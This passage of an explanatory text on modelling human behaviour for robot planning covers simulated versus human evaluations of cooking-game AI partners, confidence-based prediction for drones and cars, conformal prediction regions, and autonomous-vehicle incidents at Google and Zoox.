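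Kang and colleagues published enough numbers to check the rest of a ranking for six of the methods, although with a different kind of simulated partner. The first column below gives each AI partner's average score over the five kitchens when it played with partners trained by the same method from other starting points. The second gives the soups delivered per game with people.

| Training method | Average score with AI partners | Soups delivered with people |
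|---|---|---|
| State blocking (the new method) | 279 | 2.9 |
| FCP | 224 | 1.4 |
| IPPO (copies of itself only) | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |

The same method won both tests, but the next three methods in the simulated test delivered the fewest soups with people. E3T, which came fifth in simulation, delivered nearly as many soups with people as the winner. The simulated test paired each method with different AI partners, so the methods didn't all take the same test, and one easy kitchen has a large effect on the averages. Still, the results show that a simulated test can identify the best method without ranking the others correctly.

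### Where the ranking changed

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, had an AI partner practise with the simulated partners it handled worst, relative to how well those partners played with copies of themselves. When a behaviour-cloned model stood in for the human, this method clearly beat four rival methods in two kitchens. In tests with 40 people, it scored 38% more than the previous best method in the harder kitchen, where players can choose between two kinds of soup. In the other kitchen, Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from those of two of the rivals.

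Chaudhary and colleagues suspect that all three methods were close to the best possible score in Counter Circuit. If so, the stand-in still differed from people in a way that mattered, because the methods' scores differed with the stand-in but not with people. Their statistics also need caution, because one p-value has 180 zeros after the decimal point. Forty people who met each partner once could hardly produce a p-value that small, so the test probably treated many measurements from the same game as independent.

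*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tested a new method in five kitchens. When paired with a stand-in for the human player, whose settings the developers had tuned to human data, the method did better than the other methods in all five. With 20 people, it did better in every kitchen except the hardest, where the cooks have to work closely without colliding. One kitchen and 20 people are weak evidence, but the result fits the expectation that a stand-in's errors matter most where the players depend most on each other.

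The largest change was in Wang and colleagues' study, in the Coordination Ring kitchen:

| AI partner | Score with simulated partners | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 ± 10.0 | 40.5 ± 5.2 |
| MEP | 40.3 ± 3.5 | 53.0 ± 5.1 |
| CooT | 38.3 ± 3.7 | 63.5 ± 9.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 26.2 ± 1.8 | 51.0 ± 3.8 |

HSP ranked first in simulation but last with people. The top three methods in simulation were within noise of one another, so their order meant little. But behaviour cloning, which scored far below HSP in simulation, scored about ten points above it with people. That ten-point gap is not much larger than the uncertainties, so the reversal is likely but not certain.

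Each simulated partner in this study was a program trained with its own hidden reward, such as a small bonus for standing still, rather than a copy of a person. The researchers selected ten that called for very different responses. HSP practises with partners of this kind, which may have helped it in the simulated test. Testing with varied, strange partners can show whether a robot copes with surprises, but the average score depends on how common each type is in the set, and the researchers did not choose the ten to match the population of human cooks.

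*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested its cooking partners on 25 people because humans behave unpredictably and may adapt to their partners.

The designer of the merging car can use stand-ins to find gross faults. If her car gets stuck behind every simulated driver, she doesn't need to recruit volunteers to confirm it. She should not use stand-ins to choose between two human models with similar scores. She should also fit the stand-in and the planner's model to different drivers, since otherwise she is partly testing the car on the data used to build its planner's model. Even then, if neither group of drivers ever met a robot that cut in, both models may be wrong in the same way about how drivers respond to one, and the test won't reveal the error.

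### From simulated patients to people in virtual reality

For a robot that touches people, the human model needs a body as well as a policy. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) studied robotic caregivers that had learned to help simulated people in a physics simulator. They had real people interact with these robots in virtual reality, where a robot's mistake can't hurt anyone.

The original policies did poorly with real people, so the researchers used what they saw to revise the simulated people and retrain the robots. In a formal study with eight participants, the revised policies did significantly better, and the improved body models produced simulated people who resembled the participants more closely. The interactive test therefore helped improve the human model as well as evaluate it. Eight participants are too few to show how the robots would do with the full range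 of patients. Someone with a tremor or a stiff shoulder may move in ways that none of the eight did.

Virtual reality can also replace expensive hardware. *VRGym* (2019) had a virtual robot wave and shake hands with ten people's avatars, and notes that physical contact with a real robot could sometimes be dangerous.

The simulator's lack of danger is also a weakness. A driver who knows that a crash can't hurt him may refuse to yield more often than he would on the road, or may refuse once to see what happens. The designer can check for this by having the same people do ordinary, safe merges in the simulator and on a test track. If 85% yield on the track and 70% in the simulator, she knows roughly how far off the simulator is for ordinary merges. She has to assume that the difference is similar for dangerous ones.

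### Language models as simulated people

A designer could also use a language model to simulate the driver. The model has been trained on human writing, which provides far more data than a few kitchen recordings, and she can describe a new situation to it in words. But a model that is good at a task can still predict people badly, as in Hou's card-sorting test.

In a merge, describing a decision is also different from making it. Human writing contains many accounts of what drivers say they would do when someone cuts in, but few measurements of how hard they brake in the following second. A language model trained on these accounts may reproduce people's opinions of their own driving. It could still suggest situations and reactions that the designer had not thought of, such as a driver who flashes his lights and then speeds up anyway. Before using a language model to rank human models, she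 should compare its ranking with the one real drivers produce, as with any other stand-in.

### Designing the study

Suppose the designer has four human models left: one that treats drivers as moving obstacles, a reward-based model and two neural networks. She wants to know which one her car should plan with, and she has a driving simulator and enough money for about 40 volunteers.

The volunteers should be people whose driving was not used to build the models. If their reactions lead her to revise a model, as in the virtual-reality study, she needs new people to test the revised version, because the changes may only fix problems specific to the first group of drivers.

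All four models should run under the same planner, with the same reward, horizon and computing time. If one model runs with a better planner, any improvement could come from either the model or the planner. The volunteers should not know which model is in use, and the order of the models should vary between volunteers, because people get better at driving in the simulator during the session.

In the first part of the study, a coin toss decides whether the car merges or waits. Before each approach, she stores each model's predicted chance of yielding under both plans, and the plan the planner would choose with that model. She can then evaluate all four models on the same approaches. For each model, she averages the payoffs of the approaches in which the coin toss selected that model's plan. The gap between this average and the best average that any rule for choosing between the two plans could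 achieve estimates the planning loss, at least for these situations.

If the car merges 200 times and drivers yield 170 times, the estimated chance of yielding is 85%, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 90%. Merging is therefore worth between −12 and −1 on average. A model that always leads the car to merge in these conditions has a planning loss of about 1 to 12, and one that leads it to wait has none. If the 200 merges involved only 20 drivers, the interval should be wider, and she should calculate it by resampling drivers instead of merges. If drivers yield more often at long gaps, she needs separate estimates for short and long gaps, because the best plan may differ between them.

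Random merges can't show how drivers adapt to a car that behaves consistently, so in the second part of the study each volunteer meets one model at a time for a block of approaches, as Wang and colleagues' participants did for eight rounds. The planner chooses freely in this part. Everyone tries all four models, so she can compare each driver's behavior across them without differences between cautious and aggressive drivers affecting the comparison.

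With 40 people, she has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations between two models, where the standard deviation is that of the within-person differences. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, she needs about 126 people. If the models are closer than that, a study of this size will often find no significant difference, but that result would not show that the models are equally good.

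A researcher should write down in advance which outcome will decide between the models and which model she expects to do better. Zhang and colleagues asked seven questions about each of six AI partners, and Kang and colleagues measured scores, collisions and ratings. Measuring several outcomes is useful, but if she tests twenty and the models don't really differ, on average one outcome will still look significant at the 5% level.

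The outcomes should include what happens to the other driver, since Stratton and colleagues found that a robot can gain efficiency by making things worse for people. She should record near-collisions, hard braking by either car, the time both drivers lose, and the volunteers' ratings. A near-collision in a simulator only indicates danger, but near-collisions happen often enough for her to count them.

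She also needs the prediction errors, because they help explain the outcomes. If a model predicted the yielding correctly but the car still merged badly, she should look at the planner or the reward. If the prediction was wrong but the merge went well, the success may depend on this particular road or these payoffs, so she should try other roads and payoffs before relying on it.

Finally, some of the volunteers should come back after a few weeks of regular practice with the winning model. If they yield less often than in the first session, the yielding rate from that session overestimates how often drivers who know the car yield.

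## Checking the model while the robot is running

The simulator study measures how well the designer's model predicts drivers on average. But a particular driver on the road may be tired, lost or steering around something the car can't detect, and even a model that did well in every test can be wrong about him. Several research groups therefore have the robot check during the encounter whether its model fits the person, and plan more cautiously when it doesn't.

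### β as confidence in the model

In the Boltzmann model, β usually describes how reliably a person picks the better action. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) instead use it to describe how well the model explains the person. In their example, a quadcopter crosses a room where a woman is walking. The robot expects her to go straight to her goal, but she walks around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about. Her detour is sensible, but the robot's model explains it poorly, so a low β fits it best. The robot can't tell whether she is careless or the model lacks a feature, but it should keep farther away in either case.

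The robot holds a belief over about ten values of β and updates it after each action:

new belief in β ∝ P(action | β) × old belief in β

Suppose that in the merging car's model, easing off is worth 1 unit more to the driver than holding speed. The car considers only two values of β and initially assigns a 90% probability to the higher one. Then the driver holds his speed.

| | β = 5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
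| Belief before | 90% | 10% |
| Probability of holding speed | 0.67% | 47.5% |
| Product of the two | 0.0060 | 0.0475 |
| Belief after | 11% | 89% |

One unexpected action cuts the belief in β = 5 from 90% to about 11%, and the predicted chance that the driver eases off next from 95% to 58%. If the car uses that second figure as its estimate of the chance of yielding, the estimate is now below the 10/11 threshold for merging, so the car waits. The driver then has to ease off seven times in a row to bring the belief back above 90%.

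Lowering β can only make the prediction less certain, so with two actions, the predicted chance of easing off never falls below 50%, even for a driver who is determined to close the gap. If the penalty for a refusal were only 5, merging would be worthwhile whenever the predicted chance of yielding was above one in three, so the car would merge in front of this driver however often he had refused to yield.

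### From confidence to a flight path

The quadcopter predicts the woman's position several steps ahead by averaging over its belief about β. The probability concentrates along the direct route to her goal when β is high and spreads over everywhere she could walk when β is low.

Fisac and colleagues combine this forecast with FaSTrack, a planning method that calculates in advance how far the robot can stray from its planned path because of wind and simplified flight equations. The robot is certain to stay inside a box of that size around each planned point, as long as the disturbances stay within their assumed limits. The planner rejects any point where the woman has more than a 1% chance of being close enough to touch the box.

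The 1% limit applies to each moment separately, so a path with a 0.9% risk at each of ten moments passes. If those risks were independent, the total risk would be 8.6%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that checking each moment separately is an optimistic approximation, but point out that a person's successive positions are closely related and that the robot keeps replanning as its forecast changes.

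To test the method, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive robot with one whose β was always 10 and one whose β was always 0.05:

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three robots did about equally well.
- When people avoided the spill, the adaptive robot generally stayed farther away than the other two and also reached its goal sooner. Surprisingly, even the robot that never trusted its model came closer to people.
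- When people visited two known goals and then returned to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list of goals, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

The recorded walkers couldn't react to the quadcopter, and the model assumes that people don't react to it. That assumption is reasonable for a small drone that has to keep out of everyone's way, but poor for a car merging into traffic, where drivers react to each other.

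### Confidence in a learned predictor

A neural network trained on recorded driving has no confidence parameter β, so Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, add one to Trajectron++. This network predicts one bell curve for another driver's steering and one for their acceleration, and the variance of each is divided by β. At β = 1 the prediction is unchanged, and at 0.03, the lowest value they use, each curve is 5.8 times as wide. After each observed action, the robot updates the probability of each of these two values and uses the weighted average.

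It then needs the forward reachable tube, the set of all states the other car can reach within three seconds using controls from the predicted range. The robot car has to stay more than 1.5 metres from every position in this set. Computing a new tube whenever β changes would take too long, so Nakamura and Bansal trained a neural network in advance on a family of control ranges. Checking for a collision then takes about 4 milliseconds.

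The two scenes used to test the method are rare in the predictor's training data. In both, the robot car approaches an intersection at 21 metres per second.

| Other driver | Distance from the stop line at first warning, with confidence updates | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a U-turn from the far right lane | 52.5 m | 10.5 m |
| Runs a stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.8 m |

The updates gave the car two more seconds, and it stopped before the line using less than half its maximum braking. Without them, it braked as hard as it could and still crashed. In the stop-sign scene, Trajectron++ had predicted that the driver would stay still because the other cars nearby had.

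The safety assurance covers only drivers whose controls stay within the predicted range, and that range is narrow. Nakamura and Bansal keep the central 7.5% of each bell curve. Even at the lowest confidence, this reaches only about half an original standard deviation to either side. The tube includes paths where the driver holds the most extreme of these controls for the full three seconds, so it covers more than 7.5% of his possible paths. But a driver who turns much harder could leave the tube. Nakamura and Bansal also tuned the lowest β by hand on these two scenes, so the results don't show how well the same setting would work elsewhere.

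### Faster predictions

Averaging over every possible position, action, goal and β takes time, so earlier robots that used this method had to move slowly. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full calculation with 8,192 random samples. For each sample, the algorithm draws a goal and a β from the current belief, draws an action from the Boltzmann model, moves the simulated person one step, and repeats. A graphics processor runs all the samples in parallel.

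Predicting ten steps for one person takes 0.008 seconds on a graphics processor, or about 125 predictions per second. Compiled code on an ordinary processor took 0.229 seconds, about 29 times as long. The 300-fold speed-up that Lu and colleagues report is relative to uncompiled Python code on the same ordinary processor, which took 2.49 seconds.

The method was also tested on a real robot in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. When it predicted two people and shared a graphics processor with the planner, it made 45 predictions per second, and the robot drove at up to 1.1 metres per second. With five people and more possible goals, it made 11 predictions per second. The rate matters because a person and a robot moving towards each other at ordinary speeds come about 24 centimetres closer in a tenth of a second, which is roughly the time between predictions at the slower rate.

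Predicting more often doesn't provide more evidence about the person. Thirty camera frames of someone walking in a straight line may reflect a single decision. If the robot treats every frame as independent evidence, it will become almost certain of its model within a second.

With several people in the room, the predictions covered most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues fixed this by ruling out fast walking for anyone the camera detected as standing still. They also observed near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. People also often adjusted to the robot's movements, which the model does not account for.

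### Calibration and conformal prediction

A forecast is calibrated if events it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. A calibrated 90% region contains the person's next position in 90% of cases. A calibrated model may still fail to distinguish between people. In the earlier example with 70 patient drivers and 30 hurried ones, a model that gives every driver the same 85% chance of yielding is calibrated.

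Conformal prediction turns any predictor's past errors into a region with a chosen coverage, without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, explain the basic method:

1. Record how far the predictor missed on n past occasions, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
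2. Choose the acceptable chance of a miss, α.
3. Take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and draw a circle of that radius around the next forecast.

With 99 past errors and α = 0.1, the radius of the circle around the next forecast is the 90th smallest error, for example 0.6 metres. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A 99% region needs at least 99 past errors, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of errors recorded.

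The planner then keeps the robot outside the circle, with extra room for both bodies. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses ellipses instead of circles, because errors can be larger in some directions than in others. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses camera images to predict regions for a person's joints.

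The guaranteed coverage is an average over all moments. If dangerous moments make up 1% of the data, the predicted regions can miss the person in every one of them and still have 99% coverage.

### When the robot's plan changes the errors

Suppose the designer records her predictor's errors while the car waits behind other drivers. The errors are small, so the regions are small, and the planner finds room to merge. But drivers react when the car cuts in, so the recorded errors no longer represent the ones the predictor makes. If she records new errors and enlarges the regions, the plan changes again, and so do the drivers' reactions.

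Predictions can fail badly when they ignore how people react to the robot, as a simulation in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) shows. In it, a pedestrian moves away from a car, but the predictor deliberately leaves out this reaction. The prediction regions were based on walks without a car and had a radius of about 0.54 metres. With the car present, their coverage fell to nearly zero, against a target of 90%. A miss did not necessarily mean a collision, since the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

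They correct the region by limiting how strongly people can react:

new radius = radius measured under the old plan + sensitivity × change in the plan

The sensitivity is the most a person's path can shift for each unit of change in the robot's plan. If the measured radius is 0.6 metres, the sensitivity is 0.2 and the plan changes by 1.5 units, the new radius is 0.9 metres. The robot starts with a very wide region, runs its plan many times, measures the errors and makes a limited change. In the pedestrian simulation, the radius settled at about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at the target. In a second simulation, with quadcopters, the radius started at 8 metres and the measured errors justified reducing it to 1.31 metres. Because a new plan could change the other quadcopters' behaviour, the first update reduced the radius only to 3.82 metres. Further updates reduced it to about 1 metre.

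This guarantee applies to every new plan if the sensitivity is right. A useful value is hard to choose for a merge, because a slightly tighter gap may make a driver refuse to yield and end up 20 metres from his forecast position. A sensitivity that covers such a change would make the region very large. The method also needs many runs of each plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 1,000 per update with the pedestrian, but the car usually meets a driver only once.

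Huang and colleagues instead simulate people's reactions while the robot is running. The robot makes a plan, simulates people responding to it, calculates regions from the simulated errors, and plans again. In tests with ten simulated people, where the robot carried out five steps of each plan, coverage was 93%, compared with 85% for fixed regions. The robot reached the goal without a collision in 98% of runs, compared with 99% for fixed regions, so the better coverage didn't make it measurably safer.

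Their guarantee holds only if the plan and the simulated reactions stop changing. It also adds up the chance of a miss over every person and time step. With ten people, five steps and a 5% chance of a miss each, the sum is 250%, so there is no useful guarantee for the whole crowd. The test also favoured the method, because the simulated people followed the same collision-avoidance rule as those in the robot's internal simulation. Huang and colleagues expect tests with real people to be harder and left them for future work.

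Another approach adjusts the regions as errors occur. In Guo, Ni and colleagues' *CoCoNav* (2026), a miss enlarges the region and a success shrinks it slightly. With a target of 10% misses, the basic increase is nine times as large as the decrease, and a second term corrects any accumulated excess of misses. Before moving, the robot checks its whole planned path against the regions. If the path fails, it checks a set of manoeuvres such as slowing, stopping and turning, and if none passes, it brakes.

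Guo and colleagues limit how often the robot comes too close to someone, without assuming that braking is safe. The limit also covers moments when no manoeuvre passed the check or the robot lost track of a person. But it applies to the long-run average, so the robot can meet it over a day and still come too close several times in the same dangerous minute.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) tested a correction for changed behaviour in simulated teams of ground robots and drones. Without the correction, coverage fell below the 90% target, and fewer robots avoided collisions after the first update. But robots in a team follow known programs, so it is easier to limit how strongly they react than how strongly drivers do.

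### Errors that change the decision

A β update reacts to any unexpected action, even a swerve around a pothole that doesn't affect the merge. Conformal regions also grow with prediction errors that don't affect the plan. The hindsight regret that Nakamura and colleagues compute is high only if the robot would have done better by knowing what people were about to do.

Another test used a real robot that drives to a goal unless a pedestrian is about to block its way. In one run, the robot predicted the person's path correctly (regret 0.078, on a scale from 0 to 1). In another, it predicted wrongly but reached its goal without trouble (0.053). In a third, it wrongly predicted that the person would block its goal, drove straight on and collided with her (0.307). The robot had no explicit reward function, so each path was scored by the probability that the robot's own planning network assigned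 to it, given what the person did.

An older detector raises an alarm if the reward the robot earned ranks among the lowest of the rewards it had predicted. It flagged all 96 of the simulated driving scenes. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the simulated drivers behaved so differently from the predictor's training data that the predicted rewards were badly wrong everywhere. Regret avoids this problem because it uses what people did instead of what the robot predicted.

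For the same reason, the robot can't rely on regret for a timely warning. Nakamura and colleagues leave it to future work to develop monitors that anticipate harmful prediction errors while the robot is running.

An alarm that ignores harmless errors may also miss useful warnings. In the U-turn scene, the driver's first unexpected movement came while the robot car was still more than 50 metres away. It did no harm at that point, but reacting to it gave the car time to stop.

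### A driver who refuses at the last moment

All these checks work poorly when a person behaves as predicted until the moment of danger. Suppose the driver in the left lane eases off ten times in a row, as the car's model predicts, but then accelerates when the car starts to move over.

With the two values of β from before, the car is most confident just as it commits to the merge. Fisac and colleagues, and Nakamura and Bansal, reduce this problem by moving the belief slightly back towards its starting point or towards equal weights before each update, so that the robot gradually forgets. The table compares no forgetting with moving the belief 2% of the way towards equal weights each time.

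| Belief in β = 5 | Without forgetting | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the first surprise | 99.98% | 97.9% |
| After one surprise | 98.7% | 40% |
| After two surprises | 51% | 1% |

Suppose the robot car observes one action every half second and needs 1.5 seconds to return to its lane, and the cars will collide two seconds after the human driver starts to accelerate. With forgetting, the first unexpected action lowers the predicted chance that the driver will yield to 71%, and the robot car has just enough time to return. Without forgetting, the prediction stays at 99% until the second unexpected action, when only one second is left.

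Forgetting causes false alarms. A driver who fits the model perfectly still holds his speed in 0.67% of his actions, or about once every 75 seconds at two actions per second, and each time the car would abandon a good merge.

Faster computing helps by a fraction of a second at most, because the surprising action still has to happen before the car can respond to it. In the U-turn scene, a car travelling at 21 metres per second needs 22 metres to stop under maximum braking. If the other driver had behaved as predicted until the car was 20 metres from the line, no update could have stopped the car in time. The rule that Lu and colleagues added for people standing still makes their robot vulnerable to a similar case, in which someone waits beside its path and suddenly steps out.

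A conformal region can protect the car in advance only if it is wide enough to include the refusal. Suppose 5% of drivers refuse late and end up 20 metres ahead of the forecast. A 90% region can leave all of them out and still meet its target, while a 99% region has to include most of them, so it covers the gap and the car never merges. The designer should therefore choose the coverage based on her payoffs. With payoffs of +10 and −100, merging is worthwhile only if fewer than 1 in 11 drivers refuse, so a region that may miss 1 in 10 is slightly too permissive.

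Regions that adapt after a miss adapt too late to help with this driver, but they make the car more careful with the next one. Simulating reactions helps only if some simulated drivers refuse late. Computing regret afterwards will flag the drive, and the designer can then add drivers like this one to her training data and simulator.

She can measure how much protection the running checks give by scripting a driver in the simulator who refuses a little later on each approach. At some point, the car can no longer get back into its lane. If refusing after that point can still cause a collision, she has to change the manoeuvre itself, for example by having the car move over more slowly or accept only longer gaps.

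## Consequences of model error for safety

A driver who refuses to yield at the last moment is dangerous because the car has already acted on a prediction that he would yield. A wrong prediction can also make a robot stop for no reason, help someone do the wrong thing, or reach its goal at another person's expense. The designer needs to know which of these problems her model's errors would cause, and whether she can limit the harm without first correcting the prediction.

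### What a robot does with a wrong prediction

A robot that overestimates how readily people make room will press ahead, as the merging car does when its model predicts a 0.95 chance of yielding and the true chance is 0.85. Most of its merges still go well, so the designer may not notice the error until there is a collision. Planning makes the problem worse because the planner tends to choose plans whose value the model overestimates.

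A robot brakes, stops or takes a longer route when it overestimates danger. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Trautman and Krause called the extreme case the freezing robot problem. When a planner forecasts each person in a dense crowd separately, every path may cross a place where somebody could be, so the robot stands still. If ten people each have an independent 30% chance of stepping into the robot's path, the chance that the path stays clear is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%.

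Trautman and Krause argued that even perfect forecasts of each person may not get a robot through a dense crowd, because there may be no gap wide enough unless people step aside. People usually do step aside for one another, so Trautman and Krause proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly. But a robot that relies on cooperation can wrongly expect people to move. In Stratton and colleagues' cramped workspace, people often did not make room.

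A robot that misjudges what someone is trying to do may help them towards the wrong goal. A robot arm might steer its user's hand towards a glass of water when he is reaching for the phone. He loses a few seconds if he can push the arm away, but if he has little strength he may not reach the phone at all.

A robot can also push people into responses they dislike, even when its predictions are right. If drivers brake whenever an autonomous car cuts in, an accurate model predicts the braking, and the planner uses that prediction to cut in more often. The error is in the estimate of how much drivers mind, or in a robot reward that leaves this out. Scoring the predictions can't reveal this error because the predictions are correct. The car's recordings will also show drivers making room, and a designer who treats this as willingness will infer that they hardly mind.

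### Why errors of equal size do unequal harm

A forecast that misses a driver's position by 10 metres has the same displacement error in either direction. If the driver is farther back than predicted, the autonomous car may pass up a good gap, but if he is farther forward, it may merge into him.

The harm also depends on how much room other people have to correct the robot's mistake. Suppose the car merges at 25 metres per second in front of a driver doing 30. He needs t seconds to react, then brakes until he matches the car's speed. If the gap is g metres when the car appears in his lane, he has to brake at

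b = 5² / (2(g − 5t))

because he closes in at 5 metres per second until he reacts, and has only the rest of the gap in which to slow down.

| Gap | Braking needed if he reacts in 1.0 s | Braking needed if he reacts in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 1.3 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |
| 10 m | 2.5 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| 8 m | 4.2 m/s² | 25 m/s² |

If the model uses a reaction time of 1.0 seconds and the driver's actual reaction time is 1.5 seconds, the error is half a second in every row. At 15 metres, the driver brakes slightly harder than predicted. At 8 metres, he would have to brake about three times as hard as an ordinary car can, so he hits the merging car unless he swerves.

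### Preferred and feasible behaviour

The rows of the table differ in what the driver can still do. *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (Markkula and Dogar, 2022) describes two ranges of human behaviour. The feasible range contains every response that a person can carry out and that still achieves the task at an acceptable level, so it excludes responses that require superhuman reaction times. The preferred range is the part of the feasible range that contains the responses the person would choose. A robot that forces someone out of the preferred range makes the interaction less satisfying or less efficient. If it forces them out of the feasible range, the interaction may fail completely, and they may get hurt.

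Suppose the driver dislikes braking harder than 2 m/s² and can't brake harder than 8 m/s². If he reacts in 1.0 seconds, he can brake as gently as he likes at any gap above 11.3 metres. Between 6.6 and 11.3 metres he has to brake harder than he likes, and below 6.6 metres he can't avoid a collision by braking. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds raises both limits by 2.5 metres. Braking then can't prevent a collision at a gap of 8 metres, although a model that assumes a 1.0-second reaction time predicts that it can.

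Markkula and Dogar suggest that a model is still helpful if the behaviour it predicts lies within the person's true ranges. That condition is too weak for a planner. Nearly every driver can feasibly yield, so a model that always predicts yielding meets the condition if the ranges include all feasible behaviour. But the planner must also account for how often drivers refuse to yield.

They list three factors that raise the stakes of an imperfect model:

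- The worst outcome for the person can be anything from dissatisfaction to death.
- Designers may use the model only as a rough guide, or they may build its numbers into the robot's algorithms or safety tests.
- The person may be able to complete the task whatever the robot does, or may depend on the robot's behaviour to do so.

The merging car is at the dangerous end of all three scales. A home robot designed using a rough description of how people pass each other indoors is near the safe end. If the description is wrong, some study participants will be less satisfied and the designers will have to revise the robot.

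### Accuracy where the outcome is sensitive

Markkula and Dogar's main claim is that the more an interaction's success depends on a part of the human model, the more accurate that part needs to be. They compare two robots from earlier research. One made tea with a person who had to understand the robot's movements quickly but could move her own arms as she liked. A model of how people understand robot motion was useful to this robot, but a model of human limb movements would have made no difference. The other robot unloaded a dish rack and handed over the objects, and it needed a model of limb movements to make the handovers smooth.

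For a new task, Markkula and Dogar suggest starting from interactions between people and asking how far one could simplify some aspect of human behaviour before the outcome changed. For following another car, it may be enough for the model to keep speeds and distances within the ranges seen in human driving. But these ranges must include late reactions and excessive braking, or the robot car will not be defensive enough. Merging needs a much more detailed model, in which drivers have consistent goals, signal their intentions, respond to other people's signals and mostly follow the local rules of priority. Markkula and Dogar treat this list as a hypothesis. One way to test it is to remove one part of a model at a time and see which removals change the outcome.

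Markkula and Dogar also warn that a machine-learned model may capture every aspect of behaviour that matters without showing researchers which aspects those are. Until researchers have found them, they write, there is "no way of knowing whether the machine-learned models are fit for purpose". The warning is reasonable, because the driving network that best matched human speeds and distances in Jiang and colleagues' tests still crashed in 63% of its drives.

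The warning is too strong if taken literally. A designer who has her car merge at random in a simulator can estimate each model's planning loss without knowing which aspect of behaviour causes it. This works for common failures, but by the 3/n rule, rare ones require very long tests, so she needs to know where to look. If she knows that slow reactions matter most at short gaps, she can script slow-reacting drivers at those gaps and find the problem in an afternoon.

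Hand-written models, like learned ones, don't show what they leave out. A designer can't learn that blind spots matter from a reward-based model that has no term for them. The advantage of such a model is that she can change one weight and run the test again. With a neural network, she can change the output instead, for example by delaying every predicted reaction by half a second and checking whether the car still chooses the same gap.

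Sensitivity also depends on the plan, which is a harder problem. If the car accepts only gaps of 15 metres, a half-second difference in reaction time hardly matters. If a new model leads the planner to accept gaps of 8 metres, the same difference decides whether there is a collision. Markkula and Dogar recommend studying sensitivity separately for each kind of interaction, but the designer has to repeat the study whenever a new model or planner changes how the car behaves. Their article proposes an approach but does not test it experimentally.

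### The bus that did not yield

On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving car was preparing to turn right on El Camino Real, a wide road in Mountain View, California. It had moved towards the kerb to let other traffic pass, then stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. After letting some vehicles go by, it angled back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 miles per hour and hit the side of a bus travelling at 15 miles per hour.

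In *Scenes from the streets* (2016), Google's car project, which became Waymo later that year, described a collision between its car and a bus. The car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield, because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, who had been watching the bus in the mirror, also expected it to slow or stop. The bus was little more than a car's length behind the vehicle in front of it, according to the Associated Press' *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (2016).

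Google's engineers reviewed the incident and thousands of variations in simulation, then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than other vehicles. This corrects one kind of misjudgement, but a car driver could also have refused to yield because the gap was short. The test driver also expected the bus to yield, so asking an experienced person whether the prediction looked sensible would not have exposed this error.

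### Two recalls at Zoox

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled its software twice in 2025 after its cars misjudged other road users. In the later case, a passenger car moved less than predicted, and an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with it in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, without injuries. Zoox described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. When a car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. Above 40 miles per hour, a robotaxi that had planned its path around this prediction might be unable to avoid a collision.

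Wrongly predicting that another car will enter one's lane can be unsafe, even though it seems cautious. A planner that expects the car to cross may aim for the space behind it, which stays blocked if the car stops. This is only one possible explanation, because Zoox did not describe the path its robotaxi had planned.

Zoox paused its driverless cars and found in simulation that the problem occurred only above 40 miles per hour. It then resumed operating them, starting in areas with lower maximum speeds. The recall covered 270 vehicles, and Zoox had updated the affected ones by 17 April. The report gives no detail of how the new software makes its predictions.

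The earlier recall, in March 2025, was over unnecessarily hard braking. Zoox described two incidents from April 2024 in a chronology for the regulator. In Las Vegas, a test vehicle braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the vehicle from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, the software incorrectly predicted a collision and braked, and another motorcyclist hit the vehicle from behind. Zoox updated the software in 2024. It initially argued that neither problem was a safety defect, because such situations were rare and low in severity. It later recalled 258 vehicles, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025).

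The braking incidents show that a robot can cause harm by overestimating danger. A designer who counts only collisions with the person whose behavior the robot predicted would miss this harm, as in Las Vegas, where the cyclist was not involved in the crash.

### Making way for a school bus

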